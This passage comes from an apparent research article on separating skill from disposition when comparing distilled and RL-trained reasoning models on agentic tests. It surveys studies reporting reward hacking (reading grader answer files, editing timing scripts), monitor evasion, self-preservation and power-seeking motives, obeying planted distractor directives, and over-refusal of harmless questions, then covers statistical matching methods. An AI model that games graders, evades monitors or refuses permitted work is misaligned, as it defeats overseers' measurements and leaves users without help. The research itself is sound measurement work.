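| Skill-limited: the model can find it | $0.3 \times s$ | 21% | 13.5% |
| Fallback: the honest route fails | $0.3 \times (1 - s)$ | 9% | 16.5% |
| Both | $0.3 \times s(1 - s)$ | 6.3% | 7.4% |

The distilled student looks 7.5 points more agentic with skill-limited exploits, while the RL-trained student looks more agentic by the same amount with fallback exploits. The direct effect is zero in both cases because the two students have the same disposition. If their skill levels were swapped, as the results of Javaheri and colleagues suggest they often would be, every gap in the table would reverse.

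Running more episodes would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong explanation. With 1,000 episodes per student, either of the 7.5-point gaps would be more than four standard errors wide, so a significance test would correctly show that the rates differ, but it would not show why they differ.

A skill gap can also hide a real difference in agency. If the RL-trained student's disposition rises to 0.4 and nothing else changes, its rate with skill-limited exploits is 18%, still below the distilled student's 21%, so the model with the higher disposition looks less agentic. The direct effect of the higher disposition is 4.5 points at a skill of 0.45 and 7 points at a skill of 0.70. With fallback exploits, the RL-trained student's rate is 22% and the distilled student's is 9%. That 13-point gap is more than twice the direct effect of 5.5 points at the RL-trained student's skill.

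The design of a test partly determines which case applies. No model can honestly solve the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, so differences in honest skill don't affect the results, and the ability to find and carry out an exploit matters more. If the exploit is in plain view, such as a file of answers next to the question, finding it takes little skill, and the gap is more likely to come from what the models fall back on when they can't solve the task.

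### How closely agentic behaviour tracks skill

The earliest relevant evidence concerns chatbots' scores on benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 100% means the same order.

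Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades multi-turn conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. Tests of general capability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these alignment scores reflected capability about as much as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would track capability.

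Unsurprisingly, people prefer the answers of more capable models, and neither benchmark gives a model a chance to act. The 2024 result shows that a score labeled as a safety measure can mostly measure skill, but it provides little evidence that agentic rates also mostly measure skill.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on misaligned motives (such as self-preservation, power-seeking and exploring beyond the assigned task), harm-enabling capabilities, and evading monitors. Three of the Qwen3.5 models can run with or without a reasoning stage, so the researchers could compare each model with itself. Switching reasoning on increased both capability and misaligned motives. Each model's training was the same in both modes, so a difference in training cannot explain the increase.

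Reasoning could also raise the motive scores even if the model's skill stayed the same, because it gives the model room to write about its own continuation or about gaining resources. The finding is most useful as a warning against comparing a reasoning model with one that answers directly.

The same study also contains evidence that skill only partly explains how often models fail. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often in simulated scenarios that combined a harmful objective with a monitor to evade. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. Across all 13 models, the product of the motive, capability and evasion scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate. Multiplying the scores resembles the skill-limited rule in the table above, where a model needs both the disposition and the ability.

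The scenarios provide limited evidence about the agentic rate for two reasons. The researchers counted a failure only if the agent completed the harmful objective and the monitor missed it, so a failure required skill from the agent. Some scenarios also told the agent to do the harmful thing, such as archiving malicious code in a hidden folder, whereas the agentic rate concerns behaviour that nobody asked for.

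In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) modified Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They removed a necessary piece of information from each instruction and put it in a file or command output that the agent would naturally come across. They placed a distractor beside this cue. The distractor was an unrelated directive, such as an order to create a marker file or register a service. A well-behaved agent uses the cue and ignores the distractor.

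*Cue utilization* $U$ is the share of attempts in which the agent saw the cue and solved the task, counting only tasks it could solve with the full instruction. *Distraction resistance* $R$ is the share of attempts in which it saw the distractor and left it alone. The study's task-alignment score is the product $U \times R$. All ten agents used the same software for running commands, and each attempted every task three times.

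| Agent | Solved on Terminal-Bench | Cue utilization | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.5 carried out most of the distractors it saw, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried out almost none. Qwen-3.6-35B solved fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but was better at ignoring distractors. Mavali and colleagues conclude that capability and task alignment are only weakly related.

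The distraction resistance column is more relevant here than the alignment score, which includes cue utilization, partly a measure of skill. Across the ten agents, the correlation between Terminal-Bench score and distraction resistance is about 0.2, or about −0.5 without Claude Opus 4.7. Ten models are too few to establish either figure, and one developer's training choices can evidently outweigh a large difference in skill.

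The weak link may be partly due to the distractors. Almost any terminal agent can create a marker file, so following a distractor takes little skill. The task can also still be solved honestly, so agents aren't turning to the distractor because they failed. Harder behaviour, such as working out how to fool a grading script, could depend much more on skill. Obeying a stray directive is also a form of overcompliance, which is quite different from an agent pursuing its own goal.

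A cleaner test of the second premise keeps the model the same and makes the task harder to do honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this with 13 models. Each worked as an agent with a command line, a Python interpreter and file access, on jobs such as cleaning event logs, extracting records from a large log, or speeding up a program. The software recorded every command, and fixed rules flagged exploits, such as reading the grader's index of answers or editing the script that measures speed.

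Every task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had more data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the available shortcuts were the same. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, DeepSeek-V3's from 0.6% to 3.9%, and OpenAI o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%.

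Fallback exploits would produce this result, since the models and shortcuts stayed the same and only the work needed to solve the task honestly increased. But a harder task is not quite equivalent to a less skilled model, because a tighter time limit is also a reason to hurry. And some exploits were clearly not fallbacks. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a file with the answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed that file, as one of several changes to harden the environment, o3 solved the task honestly.

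Among the 13 models, the more successful ones sometimes exploited more and sometimes less. OpenAI's more successful models mostly exploited more. GPT-4o had a success rate of 79.5% and an exploit rate of 0.9%, compared with 87.9% and 11.8% for o3. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 84.0% and an exploit rate of 3.9%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 88.5% and never exploited. Skill seems to affect the agentic rate, but the size and direction of the effect vary between tests and model families.

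### DeepSeek-V3 against R1-Zero

Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they have the same architecture and pretraining but differ in their later training. According to the paper, V3's later training was mainly supervised, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to RL. V3 exploited in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

The samples were small because an episode can cost between $5 and $50. Each model attempted 40 instances, ten from each of four task families, plus 35 chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The statistical notes imply that each of the six steps in an instance counts as one result. If so, each model has 275 results, with about two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. The 95% confidence intervals for the exploit rates are 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

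The paper also reports a gap in every task family, with exploit rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 and 12.1% to 15.8% for R1-Zero. V3's figures cannot be simple shares of the runs described, because each family would have about 70 results and a single exploit would be 1.4%. V3's breakdown by family should therefore be given little weight, though this doesn't undermine the overall gap.

The difference in skill between V3 and R1-Zero is too small to explain the difference in their exploit rates, which were 0.6% and 13.9%. V3 completed 77.8% of tasks and R1-Zero completed 81.2%. Suppose that both models had V3's disposition. If exploits were limited by skill, R1-Zero's slightly greater skill would raise its expected exploit rate from 0.6% to about 0.63%. If models used exploits only as a fallback when they failed, R1-Zero would fail less often and its expected rate would fall to about 0.5%.

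Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. The success rates therefore need correcting, because fallbacks depend on the honest success rate, the share of tasks that a model solves as intended. R1-Zero's could be as low as 67.3%, if every run with an exploit also counted as a success, while V3's is at least 77.2%. R1-Zero would then be the less skilled of the two, but the fallback rule would still predict an exploit rate of only about 0.9% for it if it had V3's disposition.

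So the measured skill gap can explain very little of the difference in exploits. But R1-Zero writes out long reasoning before it acts and V3 does not, and this may make R1-Zero much better at noticing shortcuts, a skill that the success rate barely reflects. Huang and colleagues also found that the same model shows stronger misaligned motives with reasoning switched on, which is another reason not to attribute the whole difference in exploits to RL.

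Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after the base model, not only in RL. Thaman treats the result as strong evidence that RL-dominated training is associated with more exploitation, but says that extending it beyond this pair would need further controlled comparisons. Thaman also notes that more RL-heavy models exploit more at all four companies tested, but accepts that capability or training data could explain this.

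A larger problem for comparing distillation with RL is that V3 is not a distilled student. None of the 13 models was trained on R1-Zero's traces, and a student that was might exploit as rarely as V3 or as often as R1-Zero. Comparing V3 with R1-Zero therefore supports a claim only about RL versus conventional supervised training.

### An audit of three training methods

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models made by supervised training on curated traces, by RL and by distillation. The distilled students are DeepSeek's, and they learned from written traces just as the supervised group did. The researchers compared these models with instruction-tuned baselines, which are trained to follow requests but not to reason at length, on toxic language, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy, safety, and questions about recent events. The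 audit measures properties of a model's answers rather than agentic behaviour, but comparing training methods raises the same difficulty.

| Average over the models in each group | Baseline | Supervised on traces | RL | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers when told to ignore content rules | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
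| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

Kini and colleagues matched each model to a baseline from the same or a similar family, but did not match the groups to one another on skill, so the table does not establish that RL makes a model more toxic than distillation does. The reasoning models as a whole were well ahead of the baselines, with MATH-500 accuracy rising from 49.8% to 70.8%. Comparing them with the baselines can show what reasoning training changed overall, but not how much of the change came through skill, or whether an RL-trained and a distilled model were equally skilled when their toxicity differed.

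The groups also differ in model size. The toxicity average for RL covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 4 billion, while the distilled models range from 1.5 to 14 billion. The baseline of 17.7 is the average of all five instruction-tuned models, but only two of them are baselines for the RL group. Compared with those two, the RL group's toxicity rose by about 22 points, from 9.7 to 31.4. The distilled group's toxicity hardly changed from its own baselines, going from 20.0 to 20.3.

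The contrast nearly disappears at equal size. Under neutral instructions, DeepScaleR, the RL model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 23.6 for toxicity, and the distilled model of that size scored 23.3. This doesn't prove that the methods are equivalent, because DeepScaleR's developers made it by running RL on that same distilled model, so the two share most of their training.

The other two members of the RL group are versions of Qwen3-4B. The larger Qwen3-8B is a distilled model with no RL stage, and if the same is true of the 4-billion-parameter versions, they belong in the distilled group. The audit's comparison of RL and distillation may therefore include no model that learned to reason by RL alone.

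The refusal figures show how a lack of skill can look like a tendency to refuse. On short, harmless ethics questions that called for the answer "wrong" or "not wrong", the smallest model in the supervised group, with 1.5 billion parameters, was scored as refusing every time. With five worked examples in the prompt, its refusal rate fell to zero. It probably had trouble answering in the format the scoring expected, since five examples are unlikely to overcome an unwillingness to make moral judgements. The 7-billion-parameter model in the same group refused more than 70% of the time with or without examples, so the same explanation may not apply to it. Judged only on the test without examples, both models would have seemed overcautious.

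## Matching on benchmark accuracy

The most direct way to avoid mistaking a skill gap for a difference in agency is to compare only equally skilled students. Benchmarks seem to make this easy, since every model gets a score and students with equal scores can be compared. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train both students from one base model, in several versions or with several checkpoints of each.
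2. Choose a benchmark that has nothing to do with the agentic test, such as a set of mathematics problems.
3. Fix a tolerance, the largest gap in accuracy that will count as equal, before looking at any scores.
4. Score every candidate and pick one distilled and one RL-trained student whose scores differ by less than the tolerance.
5. Run the agentic test on that pair and compare the rates.

If the two students really are equally skilled, the difference between their agentic rates estimates the direct effect at that level of skill. Close pairs are sometimes easy to find. For example, the distilled and RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B in the study by Javaheri and colleagues were only a point apart. Where the gap is wider, researchers can train the weaker student for longer or use an earlier checkpoint of the stronger one.

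*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies a similar tolerance to a related problem. Training a model on narrow bad examples can make it misbehave in unrelated settings, but it can also make it worse at recalling facts. Some misalignment tests compare the model's answer with a correct one, so a model that recalls facts less well looks misaligned on them. The paper flags any model whose capability score falls more than 5 points below its base model's. It also pairs models trained on harmful examples with controls trained under comparable conditions that lost a similar amount of capability. The harmful examples increased the measured shift towards misalignment by 0.261 on average, compared with −0.023 for the controls, so lost capability alone does not explain the change. The pairs are stronger evidence than the flag, which would miss a 4-point loss.

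### Choosing the benchmark

The behaviour under study should not be able to raise the score on the benchmark used for matching. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer offers few shortcuts, whereas a model may pass a coding benchmark by an exploit. But a benchmark far from the agentic test may miss the skill that the test requires. Mistral's two 24-billion-parameter models, one distilled and one RL-trained, were 0.4 points apart on AIME 2024, but the RL-trained model was 5.4 points ahead on GPQA and the distilled model was 5.8 points ahead on LiveCodeBench. Researchers who matched them on AIME and then gave them a coding-agent test would be comparing models with different coding ability.

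The benchmark also needs to be hard enough. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents long tasks with some tests visible and others held out. Weaker and stronger models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so matching on those would have treated nearly all of the models as equally skilled. Only the held-out tests separated them. DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter students were nearly level on MATH-500 but far apart on AIME. A benchmark is much better for matching when both models score somewhere in the middle.

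Another problem is contamination, where test problems or near copies of them were in the training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates its skill. Distilled students may be more exposed, because they often train on hundreds of thousands of traces covering widely available problems, and their teacher may have memorized some of the solutions. The usual protection is to test on problems published after the training data was collected. A new AIME appears every year, for example, but it has only 30 problems, which is too few to measure accuracy precisely.

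The prompt can also favour one student. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models and gave both the same prompt, either the one used in RL training or the benchmark's default. They left out the worked examples that researchers usually give base models, to keep these from affecting the reasoning. The base models then often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies. A distilled student tested with the prompt from the other student's RL training could lose points in the same way without being less skilled. It therefore seems sensible to test both students with both training prompts and accept only pairs whose accuracy matches under each.

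Finally, researchers must decide how many tokens a model may generate. A short limit lowers the accuracy of whichever student writes longer answers, as probably happened when Javaheri and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens for mathematics.

Other restrictions on reasoning may also affect the two kinds of student unequally. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes an experiment that stopped Qwen3 models from writing words like "wait". The RL-based 32-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy, but the distilled models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost accuracy, especially on harder benchmarks. Model size could explain some of this, since the RL-based model was also the largest. Still, two students matched under one limit may not match under another, so the benchmark and the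 agentic test should allow the same amount of reasoning.

### Equal accuracy can hide unequal skill

Accuracy is the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt, averaged over the benchmark. An agent that meets an obstacle can often try several times, so it also matters whether the model would succeed at least once in many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt and the benchmark has $N$ problems, then

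$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right)$$

With $k = 1$, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. Two models can have the same accuracy and very different pass@k at larger $k$, as in this invented benchmark of three problems.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Accuracy | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Model Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | nearly 100% |

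RL tends to move a model towards the pattern of Model P. Yue and colleagues took base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, together with versions trained by RL, and sampled up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. In contrast, a distilled model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above its base model at every $k$.

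A large $k$ gives a model many chances to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model did for 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked at which problems account for this pattern. They sampled 256 attempts per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and sorted the problems by how often it succeeded. On training problems that this base model had solved in 65 to 128 attempts, RL raised the success rate by 36.6 points. On training problems it had never solved, the gain was 0.5 points. After RL, the model failed all 256 attempts on about a sixth of the test problems that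 the base model had solved only one to four times. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that are all wrong, so it learns mainly from the easier problems, and the model can lose the little ability it had on the hard ones.

Distillation does not always extend what a model can solve. Kim and colleagues distilled a student on correct answers from a larger model, QwQ-32B, using only questions that the base model had answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model overtook the student as the number of attempts allowed per problem grew. Of 18 problems that the base model rarely solved, the student failed to solve 7, compared with 2 for DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size. DeepSeek's student also solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7%.

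Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when the teacher's traces contain knowledge that the student lacked. This is plausible, but their student trained on at most 30,000 traces and DeepSeek's on up to 800,000, so the amount of training text could also explain the difference in results. The AIME result also rests on only 30 problems, where scores of 70.0% and 56.7% correspond to 21 and 17 correct answers.

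A distilled and an RL-trained student can have equal accuracy but different pass@k, whatever the cause. If the distilled student has a higher pass@k on tasks like finding a way round a permission block, it would find more workarounds in a long episode with many tries. It could then have the higher agentic rate even if both students had the same disposition. Researchers can guard against this by matching at $k = 1$ and again at roughly the number of tries that the agentic test allows.

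Even pass@k doesn't measure how a model reaches its answers. *ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models were more accurate than their base models because they generated more, and more varied, solutions, although their success rate per solution was lower. A model that has learned to keep trying alternatives may do the same when it meets an obstacle. Matching models on accuracy can't determine whether this is a skill or a disposition, which is partly a matter of definition.

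Kim and colleagues also happened to produce a nearly matched pair. They trained the base model on correct answers written by its own RL-trained version, and the resulting model scored 74.2% on MATH-500, compared with 74.8% for the RL-trained model. Elsewhere the paper reports 74.2% for the RL-trained model, so the 0.6-point difference between the two models is no larger than the difference between two measurements of the same model. Because both models share a base and the distilled one learned only from the RL-trained one, the pair would be a good test of whether imitation passes on agentic habits. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model could do little as an agent, so researchers would need to repeat the method with a larger model.

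### How noisy a match is

A benchmark score is an estimate based on a limited number of problems. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and it makes one attempt at each of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference between two models with similar accuracy is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single model's accuracy. The table gives both standard errors at 50% accuracy, in percentage points, along with the margin on either side of a measured difference for a 90% confidence interval.

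| Problems | SE of one score | SE of a difference | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 12.9 | ±21.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | ±5.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | ±2.6 |

On 30 problems, two students with identical scores could easily be 15 points apart in true accuracy. The table slightly overstates the uncertainty when both students answer the same problems, because they tend to fail on the same ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference on 30 problems falls from 12.9 to 9.1 points. Sampling many attempts per problem also reduces the noise, but the score still depends on which problems are in the set.

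Noise does more than blur a match. When researchers pick a pair because its scores agree, they introduce a bias called regression to the mean. Suppose that the true accuracies of a set of RL checkpoints have a standard deviation of 5 points and that a 30-problem test adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.1. A checkpoint that scores 10 points above the average is probably a fairly ordinary one that got lucky. Its expected true position above the average is

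$$10 \times \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 9.1^2} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

Matching on benchmark accuracy tends to select checkpoints that scored above their true accuracy in the weaker group and below it in the stronger group. Suppose the RL checkpoints average 50% and the distilled checkpoints 70%, with the same spread and noise in each group. A match at 60% pairs an RL checkpoint that scored 10 points above its group's average with a distilled one that scored 10 points below. Their expected true accuracies are 52.3% and 67.7%, a gap of about 15 points. If models consider exploits only after failing, and both have a disposition of 0.3 to exploit, their expected exploit rates on agentic tasks are 14.3% and 9.7%. Researchers would attribute this 4.6-point gap to a direct effect of the training method, even though that effect is zero. With a 500-problem benchmark, the expected true accuracies would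 be only about 3 points apart.

Researchers can avoid selection bias by picking the pair of models on one half of the problems and measuring its accuracy gap again on the other half. Luck on the first half does not carry over to the second, so the selection does not bias the second measurement. This only works with a large pool of problems, because splitting a 30-problem test would leave 15 to check on, which is far too few. The researchers also can't keep trying new pairs on the same second half until one passes, because that would bring the bias back.

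Researchers then have to decide whether the second measurement shows a match. A common mistake is to run an ordinary significance test, find no significant difference, and call the students equal. If the true gap were 15 points, a test on 30 problems would miss it about four times in five. Smaller benchmarks make a non-significant result more likely, so this practice rewards researchers for using benchmarks too small to detect a real gap.

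An equivalence test assumes that the models don't match unless there is enough evidence that they do. The researchers choose a margin in advance, say 5 points, and run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the RL-trained student is at least 5 points better and one against the possibility that it is at least 5 points worse. They accept the match only if they reject both possibilities. In practice, they check that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5.

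On 500 problems with independent errors, even a measured gap of zero would fail this standard, because the interval runs from −5.2 to +5.2 points. If the students' results on those problems had a correlation of 0.5, a pair could pass with a measured gap of up to about 1.3 points. On 2,000 problems, a pair could pass with a gap of up to 2.4 points, even with independent errors.

The right margin depends on how strongly skill affects the agentic rate. Under the simple rules in the earlier example, with a disposition of 0.3, a 5-point gap in skill changes the rate by at most 1.5 points. A 5-point margin is therefore acceptable for detecting a 10-point gap in the agentic rate, but too wide for detecting a 2-point gap.

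### Effective robustness and its equivalent for agency

Researchers may not need a matched pair if they know how the agentic rate usually changes with skill, because they can check whether a model's rate is higher than its skill would predict. Image-recognition researchers developed this approach for a similar problem. They wanted to know which classifiers are robust, meaning that they stay accurate on photographs collected differently from the standard test set. But classifiers that are more accurate on the standard test set also tend to do better on the new photographs, whether or not their training improved their robustness.

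Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it loses 14 points in the move and the first loses only 5. To separate the two properties, they fitted a line through the scores of models trained without any special attempt at robustness, and defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

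$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ gives the new accuracy that the line predicts from the standard one. The line is fitted on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy $x$ with $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and stretches the values near 0% and 100%. Among 204 models, most of the apparent gains in robustness were what the line predicted from higher standard accuracy.

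The equivalent for agency is

$$\text{residual}(f) = \text{agentic rate}(f) - \beta(\text{skill}(f))$$

In the earlier example of fallback exploits where the RL-trained student's disposition rises to 0.4, a line fitted to models with a disposition of 0.3 predicts a rate of 16.5% at that student's skill. The student's actual rate is 22%, and the 5.5-point residual is the direct effect. Many models never exploit, and the logit of zero is undefined. Fitting a logistic regression to the counts of episodes avoids this problem.

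Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes a model's accuracy on the new test. It plays a similar role to the total effect, and it can disagree with effective robustness. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those of a common design had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They were more accurate on the difficult frames than their low standard accuracy predicted, but less accurate than they would have been with ordinary training. A study of agency should likewise report the raw difference next to the residual.

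Safety studies do not always match models on capability. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared two RL-trained models that used equal compute. One spent 5% of its training on rewards for traits like honesty, and it did better on 44 of 53 alignment-related evaluations. The researchers did not match the two models on skill, but they saw no decline on their intelligence tests, so a loss of skill is unlikely to explain the result.

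Residuals are more informative when the line fits tightly. Accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on one set of new photographs almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00), but agentic behaviour is much less closely related to skill. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured general knowledge in models released in 2024 and 2025 by combining scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The combined score had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. Expanding the set from 21 to 40 models shrank the second correlation to −0.16, with an interval that still included −0.44. *SpecBench* measured a different behaviour and found the opposite tendency, with a smaller gap between visible and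 held-out test results in models with higher MMLU scores. Each agentic behaviour therefore needs its own line, and a line based on 20 models may be badly wrong.

Small sets of models can be even more misleading. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across 7 models, but it vanished when they tested 18. A quarter of random sets of 7 from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

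When the line fits loosely, the residual reflects all the other differences between models. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety depending on who developed them. A positive residual for an RL-trained model could therefore reflect its developer's safety training. Comparing students that one team trained from the same base model removes much of this problem.

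The residual can also depend on when in training researchers measure it. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, took image models pretrained on large datasets, fine-tuned them on a standard dataset, and calculated effective robustness after every pass through the data. It peaked partway through and on some tests vanished by the end, even as accuracy kept improving on both the standard and the new photographs. Testing only the final models would have missed the effect on those tests, which is a good reason to repeat a match at many levels of skill.

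### Matching on more than one test

When students are trained on different data, the result can also depend on which test researchers use to match them. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of images with captions. The YFCC models looked more robust when the researchers controlled for accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when they controlled for accuracy on a test made from YFCC.

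Models do relatively badly on a matching test that differs from their training data. The line then predicts a low score on the new photographs, and the model beats the prediction. Shi and colleagues fixed this by using one matching test for each training dataset and fitting a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two matching tests, expit is the inverse of logit, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from the fit. Adding the second matching test reduced the average effective robustness of models trained on LAION, another set of captioned images, from 5.96 points to 0.00. On one of the new test sets, it raised the share of variation between models that was explained from about 22% to 98%.

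The same thing could easily happen with reasoning models. A distilled student learns from whatever questions its teacher answered, and an RL-trained student learns from questions that a program can check. If the matching test resembles the RL questions more closely, the distilled student's score will understate its skill elsewhere, and the researchers will pair it with a generally weaker RL-trained student. Matching on two tests, one close to each student's training data, and perhaps on a third close to the agentic test, should make this less likely.

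Shi and colleagues note that their method requires knowing all the data each model trained on, which rules out models with private training data. They also used more than 100 models for each plane. A team comparing two students could use checkpoints instead, but neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so 100 of them contain much less information than 100 separate models.

### Composite scores and item response theory

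Another option is to combine several benchmarks into one skill score. Wang and colleagues put MMLU and GPQA on a common scale and averaged them, while Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis. The combined score is less noisy than any single benchmark, and a student can't match another model's score just by being strong in one subject. But it can hide differences that cancel out. Mistral's distilled and RL-trained models were nearly tied on average, although each was well ahead on one benchmark. The score also covers only the skills its benchmarks test, and Wang and colleagues warn that tests of static knowledge may not measure the ability to use tools and plan.

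Item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams, is a more careful way to build such a score. It estimates the skill of every model and the difficulty of every problem together, from a table of which model solved which problem. In a common version, the probability that model $i$ solves problem $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \text{expit}\left(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\right)$$

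where $\theta_i$ is the model's skill, $b_j$ is the problem's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the problem separates weaker from stronger models. With $a_j = 1$, a model with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Researchers can then match students on $\theta$, which comes with its own standard error. The method gives little weight to problems that hardly separate the models, and it allows students to take different sets of problems as long as the sets overlap.

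It can also reveal problems that favour one kind of training. If distilled students solve a problem much more often than RL-trained students with the same estimated skill, the problem may have appeared in the teacher's traces. Removing such problems should make the match fairer, but removing too many would erase real differences in skill.

The main weakness of this model is that it represents skill as a single number, so a student that improves must improve on every problem. Kim and colleagues found that RL made their model much better on problems of medium difficulty and sometimes worse on the hardest ones, which no single value of $\theta$ can represent. Using several skill numbers per model could capture this, but estimating them would require many more models and problems, and the researchers would then have to match the two students on each number.

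## Matching on task success rate

A model can do well on mathematics problems and still use a command line poorly. Mistral's two students were level on AIME 2024 but more than five points apart on programming, so they would make a poor pair for a test in a terminal. Researchers can avoid this by measuring skill on the same kind of task that the agentic test uses, with many steps, tools, files and error messages. They give the students the same tasks, pick two students that complete equal shares, and compare their rates on the agentic test.

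A success rate reflects everything a task requires, including finding the right file, reading an error message and recovering from a wrong turn. It can also be converted into a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. An evaluator could treat two student models with the same horizon as equally skilled.

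Task success depends on an agent's behavior as well as its skill, and the comparison is meant to measure behavior. An agent can succeed by using an exploit or by making more attempts than another agent would.

### Exploits that count as successes

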